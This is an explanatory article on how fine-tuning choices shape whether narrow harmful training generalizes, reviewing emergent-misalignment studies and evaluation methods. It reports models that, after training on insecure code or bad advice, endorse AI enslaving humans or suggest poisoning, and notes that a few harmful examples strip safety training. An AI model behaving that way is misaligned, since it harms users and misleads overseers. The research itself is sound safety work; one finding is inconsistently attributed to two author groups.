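# How optimization choices during fine-tuning affect which behaviours generalize

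## Fine-tuning, its settings and what it means for a behaviour to generalize

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. A large language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which turn a text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Developers first train the model on enormous amounts of text, then train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. This second stage is called safety training, or alignment. Companies and researchers then fine-tune the model for their own purposes, such as writing code or answering medical questions. They usually choose the data carefully, but they often accept defaults for how far the weights move at each step, how many steps to take and which saved copy of the model to keep. Those choices may affect how the model behaves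 on prompts that the fine-tuning data never covered.

### What happens in a training run

Each fine-tuning example pairs a prompt with the reply that the developer wants. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the objective as a search for the change in weights, $\Delta\theta$, that makes those replies most probable:

$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta+\Delta\theta)$$

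Here $\theta$ is the weights of the starting model, $s_i$ is the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation), $u_i$ is the user's message and $a_i$ is the target reply. The loss is the sum over all $m$ examples, and it falls as the model gives the target replies more probability.

Nobody can solve for $\Delta\theta$ directly, so training proceeds in small steps. At each step, the computer uses a batch of examples to calculate the gradient, which is how fast the loss would rise as each weight increases. It then moves each weight in the direction opposite to its gradient. In the simplest method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the new weights are $\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha g_t$, where $g_t$ is the gradient and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which scales the size of the step.

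The usual optimizer for language models is AdamW, which Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, built from an older method, Adam. It keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)g_t \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)g_t^2$$

and then takes the step

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta_t\left(\frac{\alpha\,\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} + \lambda\theta_{t-1}\right)$$

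The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, and the tiny $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are typically 0.9 and 0.999. The multiplier $\eta_t$ is the schedule, which sets how the learning rate changes during a run. The last term is weight decay, which pulls each weight a little towards zero at every step, whatever the data.

Because of the division in that formula, a weight whose gradient keeps the same sign moves by roughly the learning rate at each step, whether the gradient is large or small. At a learning rate of 0.00001, 43 steps could move it about 0.0004 from its starting value. The learning rate and the number of steps together therefore put a rough limit on how far fine-tuning can move a model's weights.

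Many fine-tuning runs freeze the original weights. The method in *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation, does this and trains small matrices that are added to them. A weight matrix $W_0$ becomes $W_0 + BA$, where $B$ is tall and thin and $A$ is short and wide. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of trainable parameters as $n_{lr}(n_{in}+n_{out})$, where $n_{lr}$ is the rank and $n_{in}$ and $n_{out}$ are the matrix's input and output dimensions. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 8 therefore has 65,536 trainable parameters instead of nearly 17 million. In LoRA, weight decay shrinks $A$ and $B$, which pulls the model back towards its starting point, whereas in full fine-tuning it pulls the weights themselves towards zero.

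A run by Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, illustrates the remaining terms. They used 5,400 coding examples and a batch size of 128, meaning 128 examples per step. One pass through the data, called an epoch, therefore took 43 steps, the last with only 24 examples. They trained for one epoch using LoRA at rank 32 and saved a checkpoint, a copy of the weights, every five steps. Halving the batch size would have roughly doubled the number of steps and made each gradient noisier. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned on 10,000 examples with a batch size of 4, so one epoch took 2,500 steps. The weights can therefore move by very different amounts in one epoch, depending on the run.

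### Why the data leave generalization open

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on several thousand medical questions, each with a reckless answer. The model may learn a narrow solution, which confines the trained behaviour to its training domain, so that it gives bad medical advice but otherwise behaves as before. Or it may learn a broad solution and become harmful everywhere. The two models can match in the probability they assign to each training answer. If they do, their loss is identical and nothing in the dataset favours either. They would also score alike on held-out medical questions, so such a test could not tell them apart.

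A behaviour can also generalize beyond poisoned recipes while staying much narrower than general malice, and Dubiński and colleagues deliberately produced such a case. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which contained a poisonous ingredient, and every poisoned recipe was a fish dish. The model never gave a misaligned answer when asked how to make a quick buck or what to do when bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the question mentioned boredom on a fishing trip.

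This situation is called underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it could produce many different models that perform equally well on held-out data of the same kind. In image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and health records, they trained models that performed equally well on the ordinary test but differently on stress tests, which probe behaviour under changed conditions. Often the models differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. They warn that choices made for convenience, such as step size schedules, can determine how a model behaves in use even when they don't change its ordinary test score.

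When several solutions fit the training data equally well, the optimizer's path through weight space may determine which one the network reaches. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that a neural network's loss has many low points, and different optimizers can end in different ones. If the loss were a single bowl, optimizers would differ only in speed. In one of their experiments, small networks learned to recognize handwritten digits two classes at a time. Networks trained with Adam forgot the earlier classes far more sharply than networks trained with Shampoo, another optimizer, and lowering Adam's learning rate did not fix this. *Identity Crisis* (2019) likewise found that image networks trained with different optimizers gave drastically different outputs on test inputs. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026)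 found the same in financial forecasting, even when the test errors were statistically indistinguishable.

None of those networks was a chat model, and the comparisons mostly swap one optimizer for another, which few people do when fine-tuning. The evidence from language models is thinner. Schreiber and Goldstein ran their insecure-code training (described below) on 12 open models, nearly all with two seeds. Three became significantly misaligned on only one seed. For Llama-3.1-70B, the gap from a harmless control was 2.06 points on a ten-point scale with one seed and 0.99 with the other. That looks like underspecification, although with two seeds and a noisy score, some of the difference may be measurement error. However, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tested 29 learning rate schedules on one model and one domain and found none that gave better broad alignment at a similar or lower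 training loss. A test on one model and domain cannot rule out an effect, but the result should lower confidence that a better schedule exists.

Even when the training data underspecify a behaviour, they still affect how it generalizes. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far each test prompt lay from the harmful training data in the model's internal representation before any fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models tended to give less harmful answers to more distant prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Recasting the same content between advice and code cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. Generalization is therefore a matter of degree, with "narrow" and "broad" at the ends of a range. It remains unclear how much the training settings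 move a model along that range once the data are fixed.

### Emergent misalignment and shallow alignment

The best-known case of a narrow dataset with broad effects is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful data becomes broadly harmful. Jan Betley, of the nonprofit Truthful AI, and colleagues reported it in February 2025. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they assembled 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies it with a security flaw that it doesn't mention. After fine-tuning on these, GPT-4o wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also said that AI should enslave humans and suggested muffins laced with antifreeze to a user who had tired of her husband. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set,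 while GPT-4o without this training almost never did. The 5.9% figure is fairer because the researchers picked the first set after seeing which questions gave interesting results.

Any fine-tuning might disturb a model, so an effect like this needs a control, the simplest being the same training with secure code. In Schreiber and Goldstein's replication on GPT-4o, 7.5% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code and 0.2% after training on secure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, made the same comparison at OpenAI with health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, generating a correct and an incorrect answer to each query. Training on the incorrect answers produced broad misalignment in every subject, while training on the correct ones did not.

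Betley and colleagues also ran a control in which the user explains that the insecure code is for teaching. They found no broad misalignment in models trained on this data, even though the assistant's responses still consisted of insecure code. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) confirms that these models write insecure code about as often as models trained without the explanation. This suggests that the intention implied by the examples matters more than the flawed code itself.

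That control is less convincing than it first seemed. Dubiński and colleagues found significant misalignment in GPT-4.1 after the educational training when they added cues from the training prompts to their test questions. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the educational models did no better than those trained on ordinary insecure code, even without such cues. Between 4.5% and 7.3% of the educational models' answers were misaligned, compared with 1.8% to 5.3% for the insecure-code models, though the intervals were wide and overlapping. The comparison with secure code remains stronger evidence for the effect.

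Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, give the current definition. Fine-tuning must increase the misaligned behaviour on prompts outside the training domain and with content outside it, and the increase must be a real change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. A model trained on bad medical advice that then gives more of it does not qualify. They describe the cause as contested. Some researchers hold that fine-tuning strengthens a villainous persona latent in the model, while others attribute the behaviour to the intent implied by the data or to the training process itself. Li and colleagues cite a further argument, that broad misalignment is easier to induce than narrow misalignment. The comparison in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* covers eight models and 13 datasets but uses only one training configuration and one seed, so it cannot show what the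 settings contribute.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) uses "shallow alignment" to describe a weakness in which safety training changes mainly the first few tokens of a model's replies, enough to produce an opening such as "I cannot". If a reply begins some other way, little prevents the model from continuing with harmful content. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models this way, but bases that description on the 2024 finding.

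### Three questions that are easily confused

Discussions of fine-tuning and safety often run together three questions, which call for different experiments.

Later fine-tuning can erode the safety that a model already has. Researchers measure this by sending the model harmful requests and recording the share it answers instead of refusing, called the attack success rate. Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards by fine-tuning it on 10 harmful examples, for under $0.20. Fine-tuning on ordinary instruction datasets, such as Alpaca and Dolly, also weakened refusals, though less. In experiments by Qi, Panda and colleagues, just six gradient steps on 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 1.5% to 87.9%.

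Tests of whether narrow harmful training spreads use innocent prompts and look for malicious answers. This kind of damage can occur even when a model still refuses harmful requests. Schreiber and Goldstein's insecure-code GPT-4o refused 98.1% of harmful requests, against 99.0% for the secure-code model, but its accuracy on a deception test fell from 50.0% to 26.9%. A developer who checked only refusals would have passed it. Models can also learn to comply with harmful requests while showing less of this damage. Betley and colleagues compared their model with jailbroken ones, which had learned to comply, and the jailbroken models gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often. Safety training also seems to offer little protection against the spread of harmful training. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse, and training on incorrect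 advice misaligned it about as much as the ordinary version.

Whether safety training generalizes, so that good behaviour learned on some prompts carries over to others, is a separate question because developers want this kind of spread. A setting that confines a trained behaviour to its own domain would limit the damage from harmful data, but it would also limit the benefit of data meant to make the model safe.

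Results on this last question depend heavily on the test prompts. Wang and colleagues took a model misaligned by insecure code, fine-tuned it on benign examples and found the misalignment gone after 200 of them. Dubiński and colleagues tried a similar repair with up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. Their models could look aligned on the standard questions, but even after all 10,000 examples they gave misaligned answers when the prompt carried a cue from the old training data, such as an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. The repair had generalized less far than the answers to the standard questions suggested. This is only partial evidence about real safety training, which includes refusals as well as the kind of general chat data used here.

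## How to measure which behaviours have generalized

Suppose a developer fine-tunes one model on reckless medical advice at two learning rates, and the lower rate produces fewer malicious answers to innocent questions. The lower rate may have confined the bad behaviour to medicine, but the model may also have learned less of everything, or the difference may be due to the choice of test questions. To tell these explanations apart, the developer needs four measurements at each learning rate: skill at the trained task, behaviour outside the training domain, the coherence of the answers, and the behaviour of a control model trained the same way on harmless data.

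### The four measurements

Task skill has to come from examples outside the training set, since a model can memorize the ones it trained on. Schreiber and Goldstein scored the security of each checkpoint's code on held-out tasks and converted the scores into a percentage:

$$\text{task progress} = \frac{S_{\text{start}} - S_{\text{now}}}{S_{\text{start}} - S_{\text{end}}} \times 100$$

$S$ is the security score, which falls as the model learns to write flawed code. Expressing the change in $S$ as a percentage of its total change over the run works for comparing checkpoints within that run, but not for comparing two learning rates, because a run that barely learned the task would still reach 100% at its last step. Comparing learning rates requires the raw scores.

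For behaviour outside the domain, Domingues and colleagues sorted 3,202 test questions into 15 subject categories and dropped those that matched the training data. A model trained on insecure code, for instance, was not tested on requests for malware. They then compared how often each of eight behaviours, such as deception and discrimination, occurred before and after fine-tuning:

$$\Delta_b = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

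The denominator is how much worse the model could have become. Dividing by it makes rare and common behaviours comparable, but it also magnifies changes in behaviours that were already common. For example, Google's Gemma-4-31B gave deceptive answers on 70% of the deception items before any fine-tuning, so its average rise of 12 percentage points became a shift of 0.425. The raw rates are therefore worth reading too.

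*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* explains that a judge that checks whether a text endorses harm may rate incoherent text as misaligned. Researchers therefore usually call an answer misaligned only if it scores below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

This filter can mislead in the other direction. In one of that paper's experiments, the researchers altered a model's internal activity by increasing amounts. The rate of misaligned answers rose while the model stayed fluent, then fell at the next increase because few answers were coherent enough to count. From the rate alone, the model would have seemed to be recovering. A learning rate high enough to damage a model's fluency could have the same effect, so every report of a misalignment rate should include the share of answers that were coherent.

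Domingues and colleagues found that this share fell by 26.5 percentage points in Qwen3-8B. The ranking of the shifts did not change when they repeated their analysis using only items they could score for both the original and the fine-tuned model. Lost ability is harder to rule out as an explanation. Ministral-3-14B had the largest shift of their eight models but also lost 6.7 points on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and instruction following, so some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence.

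A good control differs from the harmful run only in how harmful its answers are. Wang and colleagues, for example, paired their incorrect answers with correct ones. Domingues and colleagues used controls with the same prompts as the harmful data for 12 of their 13 datasets. The average shift was −0.023 for the controls and 0.233 for the harmful runs. The exception was secure code, whose prompts differed from those of the insecure code. Training on secure code shifted Ministral-3-14B by 0.275, while no other control exceeded 0.090. Part of insecure code's apparent effect on that model may therefore come from training on any kind of code.

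Harmless data can also produce misaligned answers. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on unpopular tastes in art and music, and separately on accurate answers with an excrement theme. They classed 5.9% and 4.5% of the coherent answers as misaligned, respectively. An earlier study they cite found 4.0% after training on insecure code. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues used a learning rate ten times that of Domingues and colleagues and trained for three epochs instead of one. The data also differed, so it is unknown how much the settings contributed, but a control trained at one setting cannot replace a control trained at another.

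Measuring the effect of harmful data requires a control fine-tuned on harmless data, even when the starting model's score is known, because harmless fine-tuning can also change the score. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment, GPT-4o scored 75.5% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, before fine-tuning, 83.0% after training on secure code and 63.5% after training on insecure code. The model trained on insecure code therefore scored 12 points below the starting model but 19.5 points below the control. A fair test of two learning rates needs four runs, one on harmful data and one on harmless data at each rate, and compares the gap between harmful and harmless runs at one rate with the gap at the other.

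### Comparing runs that have learned equally much

If a developer compares settings after a fixed number of steps, the one that looks safest may simply be the one at which the model has learned least. At a learning rate of zero, for example, the model would stay exactly as safe as before because it would learn nothing. In most of the comparisons in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, misalignment grew as the training loss fell. Across its runs with different schedules, the correlation between training loss and alignment score reached 0.84 on the largest set of harmful questions.

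To compare runs fairly, developers can save checkpoints throughout each one and compare those with the same loss. Suppose a run with a low learning rate ends at a loss of 1.2 with 3% of its answers misaligned, while a run with a high rate ends at 0.9 with 12%. The developer should check how many of the high-rate run's answers were misaligned when its loss passed 1.2. If it was also 3%, stopping that run early would have achieved as much as lowering the learning rate. If it was already 8%, the lower rate may have led to a narrower solution.

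*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* uses a stricter test to compare learning rate schedules. It looks for pairs of runs where one run has both lower training loss and a better alignment score, and reports the largest such gap. A run cannot do well on this test by learning less. But the largest gap among many pairs is also the most likely to be partly due to luck.

Models with equal loss can still differ in skill. The loss covers every token in the target replies, so a model can lower it by matching their style or memorizing examples, without giving worse advice on new questions. Measuring the loss on held-out examples accounts for memorization but not for style. In some runs the loss drops quickly and then levels off, so it barely distinguishes the later checkpoints. If matching models on loss and matching them on skill give different answers, matching on skill is probably better, because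 skill is what the developer wanted from the training.

### Picking a winner by chance

Suppose 29 runs all have the same true misalignment rate of 10%, and a developer tests each with 400 independent answers. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{400}} = 0.015$$

or 1.5 percentage points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the expected distance of the best of $n$ runs from the true rate, in standard errors, is

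$$n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution. For 29 runs this comes to about 2.03. The best run should therefore show a rate of about 7%, and by symmetry the worst should show about 13%. One setting would seem to have nearly halved the misalignment of another, although all 29 are identical. The expected advantage is 1.54 standard errors with 10 runs and 2.51 with 100, so even a modest search is enough to mislead.

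Answers to the same question are correlated, so 400 answers to eight questions give less information than one answer to each of 400 questions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* shows how much this can matter. The largest gap between a run and one with higher loss was 16 to 17 points out of 100 on its original 24 questions, but between 1.5 and 4.1 points on the sets of 200 or more.

If such a gap were due only to chance, it would shrink roughly with the square root of the number of questions, so going from 24 questions to 200 would shrink it by a factor of 2.9. On everyday user questions, the gap in alignment scores shrank by a factor of 2.4, from 9.91 to 4.13, and the gap in harmlessness scores by a factor of 4.6, from 18.76 to 4.05. These factors are close enough to 2.9 to suggest that most of the original gap was noise, though there could still be a real difference of a point or two.

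A developer who finds a promising setting should test it again with fresh questions and new random seeds. More questions alone aren't enough, because in Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, changing the seed moved the gap between Llama-3.1-70B and its control by about a point. If two learning rates differed by that much on one seed each, that would be very weak evidence that the learning rate caused the difference.

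Running many significance tests also produces false positives. Schreiber and Goldstein tested 23 combinations of model and seed at the 5% level, so they could expect about one false positive even if insecure code had no effect. They found seven significant results, six of which remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. Hand-picked questions also make an effect look larger. On GPT-4o, the difference between insecure and secure training was 0.78 standard deviations on the original eight questions and 0.60 on Schreiber and Goldstein's own set of 240 prompts.

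### How response length produced a false recovery

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, show how a superficial difference between datasets can look like a lasting change in a model. They tested whether a model that had been misaligned and then repaired would be easier or harder to misalign again. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in three phases on 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky and a safe answer. One sequence used risky, safe, then risky answers, and the other used safe, risky, then safe answers. They tried both a rank-1 and a rank-32 LoRA, and tested checkpoints by sampling 50 answers to each of eight innocent questions.

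In the bad-good-bad sequence, misalignment rose sharply during the first bad phase, then collapsed within about 40 examples once the safe data began. It stayed low even when the risky data returned. In the good-bad-good sequence, the misalignment rate fluctuated more, but 40 safe examples again reduced it steeply. These results seemed to show that emergent misalignment is superficial, and that a small amount of good data both removes it and protects against its return.

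Then Rao and colleagues noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they adjusted the safe answers to a similar length and repeated the cycle, the repaired model became misaligned again, so its apparent immunity had depended on length. The effect on the speed of the repair is less clear. According to the abstract, rapid realignment largely disappeared, but the results section mostly describes the return of misalignment and still shows the model realigning quickly after the lengths were matched.

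Gupta and colleagues do not establish why length mattered. Longer answers contain more tokens, so 40 long examples may train the model more than 40 short ones. The model may also have learned to treat length as a cue. The experiment covers one model, with the main results in one domain, though they report similar trends with medical advice. Even so, it exposes a weakness in any control whose answers differ from the harmful ones in anything besides harmfulness. They recommend matching contrasting examples on topic, length, tone and style.

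Rao and colleagues also tested whether the weights alone could reveal the onset of misalignment, which would make expensive behavioural tests unnecessary. Earlier work by Turner and colleagues had reported that the LoRA weights turn sharply at the moment a model becomes misaligned. To look for such a turn, Rao and colleagues compared the weights $v_t$ at step $t$ with those five steps earlier and five steps later:

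$$\cos\left(v_{t+5}-v_t,\; v_{t-5}-v_t\right)$$

The measure is −1 if the weights are moving in a straight line and +1 if they have completely reversed direction. It spiked around step 200 of the first bad phase, but the spike did not coincide with the rise in misalignment. Later phases had no such spike, although the model's behaviour was still changing. The measure rose and fell throughout, more strongly in later cycles, whether the model was getting better or worse. Gradients were generally smaller on safe data than on risky data, but their size didn't show when behaviour changed either.

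These results count against using a turn in the weights as a warning sign, but they do not rule out every weight-based signal. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work on 7-billion-parameter models in which researchers detected emergent misalignment by checking whether the weights were moving in a direction known to produce it. That method requires knowing the direction in advance, and it is untested on the large models where Schreiber and Goldstein found the strongest effects.

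### What different judges and scores count

The easiest way to score safety is keyword matching. A program looks for stock phrases of refusal, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", and counts every other reply to a harmful request as a successful attack. It therefore counts gibberish as compliance, and counts a reply that apologizes and then gives the instructions as a refusal. Fine-tuning can change a model's habitual phrasing, which makes these errors more likely when comparing fine-tuned models. Keyword matching is also useless for innocent questions, because the model has nothing to refuse. Rao and colleagues also tried StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests, but found no strong signal of emergent misalignment.

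Most studies of emergent misalignment therefore use another language model as the judge. Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers in several ways to see how much the result depended on the judge. The table shows the misalignment rates for their model trained on unpopular tastes.

| Judge and scoring method | Borderline scores count | Borderline scores don't count |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, most likely score | 9.62% | 3.72% |
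| GPT-4o mini, weighted average | 5.88% | 5.88% |
| GPT-5 mini, single score | 12.87% | 8.02% |

The highest rate is more than three times the lowest, although the answers are identical. Borderline scores matter because judges often give round numbers, including exactly 30. For a model trained on bad legal advice, counting a score of 30 as misaligned raised the rate from 26.87% to 42.00%. A weighted average multiplies each possible score by the probability that the judge assigns to it and adds up the results. This avoids the problem because the total is seldom a whole number, but it cannot correct a judge that is too harsh or too lenient.

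Scores also depend on the judge's instructions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* had the judge rate how well answers aligned with human values and, separately, how harmless they were, for which gibberish or unhelpful answers did not count as harmful in themselves. On 200 everyday questions, the models averaged 34 out of 100 for alignment but 68 for harmlessness.

Agreement between judges is only weak evidence that they are accurate. Domingues and colleagues used two judges from different companies and measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The judges reached 0.80 with each other, but only about 0.6 with a human annotator. The human labelled a sample weighted towards difficult cases, which probably explains part of the difference, but the judges may also make the same mistakes. On deception, their agreement with the human was only 0.44 and 0.36.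 This matters because deception was the behaviour that shifted most in nine of the 13 datasets.

Rankings of models change less than absolute rates when the scoring method changes. Domingues and colleagues tried 15 combinations of cut-offs for alignment and coherence, and none changed the ranking by more than a swap of two neighbouring models. Schreiber and Goldstein compared average scores with the proportion of very low scores, and both measures identified the same seven cases of emergent misalignment before correction for multiple tests. However, the models in these studies differed greatly from one another. Models trained with two different learning rates might score only a few points apart, and the choice of judge could then easily determine which one looks safer.

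A small set of questions can roughly measure how much a model has changed but miss which behaviours have changed. Across the 104 fine-tuned models that Domingues and colleagues tested, the misalignment rate on the original eight questions correlated at 0.84 with the average shift on their much larger test. Yet models trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on those eight questions, while their discrimination score shifted by 0.18. A single question can be even more misleading. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat, and tested it with an instruction to answer in a code template. Misalignment rose overall with the share of insecure code, but on a question that offered the model one wish, it peaked at an intermediate share and then fell.

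### Probing how deep a change goes

Two models can give the same answers but differ in how easily further training changes their behaviour. One test is to retrain misaligned models on harmless data and count how many examples each needs before the misalignment disappears. A developer can then reintroduce the harmful data and see whether the misalignment returns faster than it first appeared, which would suggest that the retraining had not fully removed it. The same approach can measure how durable good behaviour is, by counting how many harmful examples it takes to undo a model's safety training.

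For a fair comparison, both models need the same retraining data and settings, because a higher learning rate or longer answers could make any repair look quicker. They should also start from similar rates of misalignment, since a model at 5% has less to remove than one at 20%.

Another approach is to put a reminder of the training data in the prompt, without changing the weights. In the mixed-data experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, less than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the training data. With a code template as the reminder, the rate was 22.3% for a model trained on only 20% insecure code. A control model should get the same template, because an odd instruction can change a model's answers regardless of its training.

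## Why training often finds the broad solution before the narrow one

Training on reckless medical advice usually leads to the broad solution rather than the narrow one. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict this. To find out why it happens, the researchers forced a model to learn the narrow solution and compared it with the broad one that ordinary training produces. The broad solution fitted the training data better with a smaller change to the weights, and it held up better when the researchers disturbed those weights.

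### Forcing a model to stay narrow

GPT-4o wrote the training data. For each topic, such as medicine, it listed subtopics, wrote harmless questions about each one, and answered every question twice, once correctly and once with a subtle error. The correct answers served as the control. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) reported in a talk with the same title that every model they tested became broadly misaligned. They had trained models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

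The team's research post, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, describes their search for the narrow solution. After training on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, their model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. They first mixed in good advice from other fields, but the model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad advice. Broad misalignment reached zero when they diluted the bad advice 1:12, but by then the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time, so it had barely learned the task.

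What worked was a KL penalty, a training term that keeps the model's output probabilities close to those of a reference model. With the original chat model as the reference, the objective becomes

$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ L_{\text{medical}}(\theta_0+\Delta\theta) + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}_{\text{other}}(p_{\theta_0},\, p_{\theta_0+\Delta\theta})$$

The first term is the usual loss on bad medical advice. The second measures how far the fine-tuned model's token probabilities differ from the chat model's on text from other fields. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of this second term, the penalty. To create the text, the team gave GPT-4o each medical question with its correct and incorrect answers and asked it to write an example in another field, such as finance, with as similar a structure as possible. They applied the penalty to both the correct and incorrect answers in these examples.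 With a large enough coefficient, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

Some models trained with weaker penalties also scored 0% on the general questions, but they showed misalignment when the team multiplied the fine-tuned weights by a larger factor. These models had learned the broad behaviour, and the penalty had only kept it too weak to show. At higher penalty coefficients, scaling the weights no longer brought out the misalignment, and the team used only those models in the comparison.

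Training for many passes over a tiny dataset could also produce a narrow model, using about four examples for a rank-1 LoRA and 15 to 25 for a rank-32 one. But these models gave bad medical advice much less often, and some gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin.

### Efficiency and stability

The team compared broad and narrow versions of three solutions: a steering vector (a list of numbers added to the model's internal activity), a rank-1 LoRA and a rank-32 LoRA. All of them acted on layer 24 of a 48-layer model.

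Efficiency is the loss a solution reaches for a given size of weight change. The size, or norm, $\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Rescaling a solution to norm $r$ without changing its direction gives

$$E(r) = L\left(\theta_0 + r\,\frac{\Delta\theta}{\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert}\right)$$

where $L$ is the loss on the bad medical advice. A solution is more efficient than another if its $E(r)$ is lower at the same $r$. The narrow solutions typically needed a larger norm to reach their lowest loss, and even there their loss was higher than that of the broad solutions. The broad models also gave more bad advice on held-out medical questions.

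Stability is how little the loss rises when noise disturbs the solution. If $x$ is the trained adapter and $y$ is random noise at right angles to it, the disturbed adapter is

$$x' = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,x + \varepsilon y$$

and the measure is $L(x') - L(x)$, a relative of the sharpness measures used elsewhere in machine learning. If $y$ is as long as $x$, then at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ the adapter keeps about 95% of its original component and moves by about 30% of its own length. At every noise level, and for all three kinds of adapter, the loss rose more for the narrow solution. Some of that gap may come from size alone. The noise is proportional to the adapter, so a larger adapter moves further in absolute terms at the same $\varepsilon$.

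A broad solution makes a small change to the weights but not to the model's outputs. The broad models' output probabilities differed from the chat model's about twice as much as the narrow models' did, on both medical and general questions. Soligo and colleagues also found that, at a given norm, the broad solution had more effect on the model's predictions of pre-training text.

The most informative test was to train a narrow model further without the KL penalty. Both the steering vectors and the LoRA adapters returned to the broad solution. If the two solutions had fitted the data equally well, the loss would not have moved the model from one to the other. The data leave generalization open, since a narrow model can learn the task, but in this case they slightly favour the broad solution.

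### Why the smallest change is often a broad one

A toy model shows how training can produce a broad solution without any penalty or instruction favouring one. Suppose one weight, $w_b$, makes answers harmful on every subject, and another, $w_n$, makes them harmful only on medical questions. Suppose $w_b$ has three times as much effect on the output because the model already has a strong internal representation of general harmfulness. The harmfulness of a medical answer is then $3w_b + w_n$. Both weights start at zero, and the training target for this sum is 1.

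The narrow solution sets $w_n = 1$ and leaves $w_b$ unchanged, which fits perfectly. But gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its effect on the output, so $w_b$ moves three times as fast. Training ends at $w_b = 0.3$ and $w_n = 0.1$. This change has a norm of 0.32, the smallest of any exact fit, compared with 1 for the narrow solution. The broad weight supplies 90% of the harmfulness, and that 90% appears on every subject.

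When gradient descent converges on a linear model trained with squared error, it ends at the perfectly fitting solution nearest its starting point. Language models are not linear, and AdamW rescales the step for each weight, so this guarantee doesn't carry over exactly. It is still plausible that fine-tuning favours nearby solutions, because a run is short and can't move the weights far.

The toy model assumes that the broad weight is the more effective one. A commenter on *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* offered one reason why "harmful if the topic is medical" should be less effective than "harmful". A model with the conditional rule has to classify each question as medical or not, and some questions are borderline, such as one about jaw pain, which could be medical or dental. If the model gives only a 95% probability that a question is medical, it has to hedge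 between harmful and harmless answers.

A conditional model that is not certain a question is medical has a higher training loss than an unconditional one, even though every training question is medical. In a hypothetical example, a single word turns good advice into bad. The unconditional model gives that word a probability of 0.9, and the original model would have given it 0.01. The unconditional model's loss on the word is $-\ln 0.9 = 0.105$. A conditional model that is 95% sure the question is medical gives it $0.95 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.01 = 0.856$, for a loss of 0.156. An all-or-nothing rule that wrongly treats one medical question in 20 as non-medical has a much higher average loss, 0.330, because the logarithm makes the loss large when the model gives the word a low probability.

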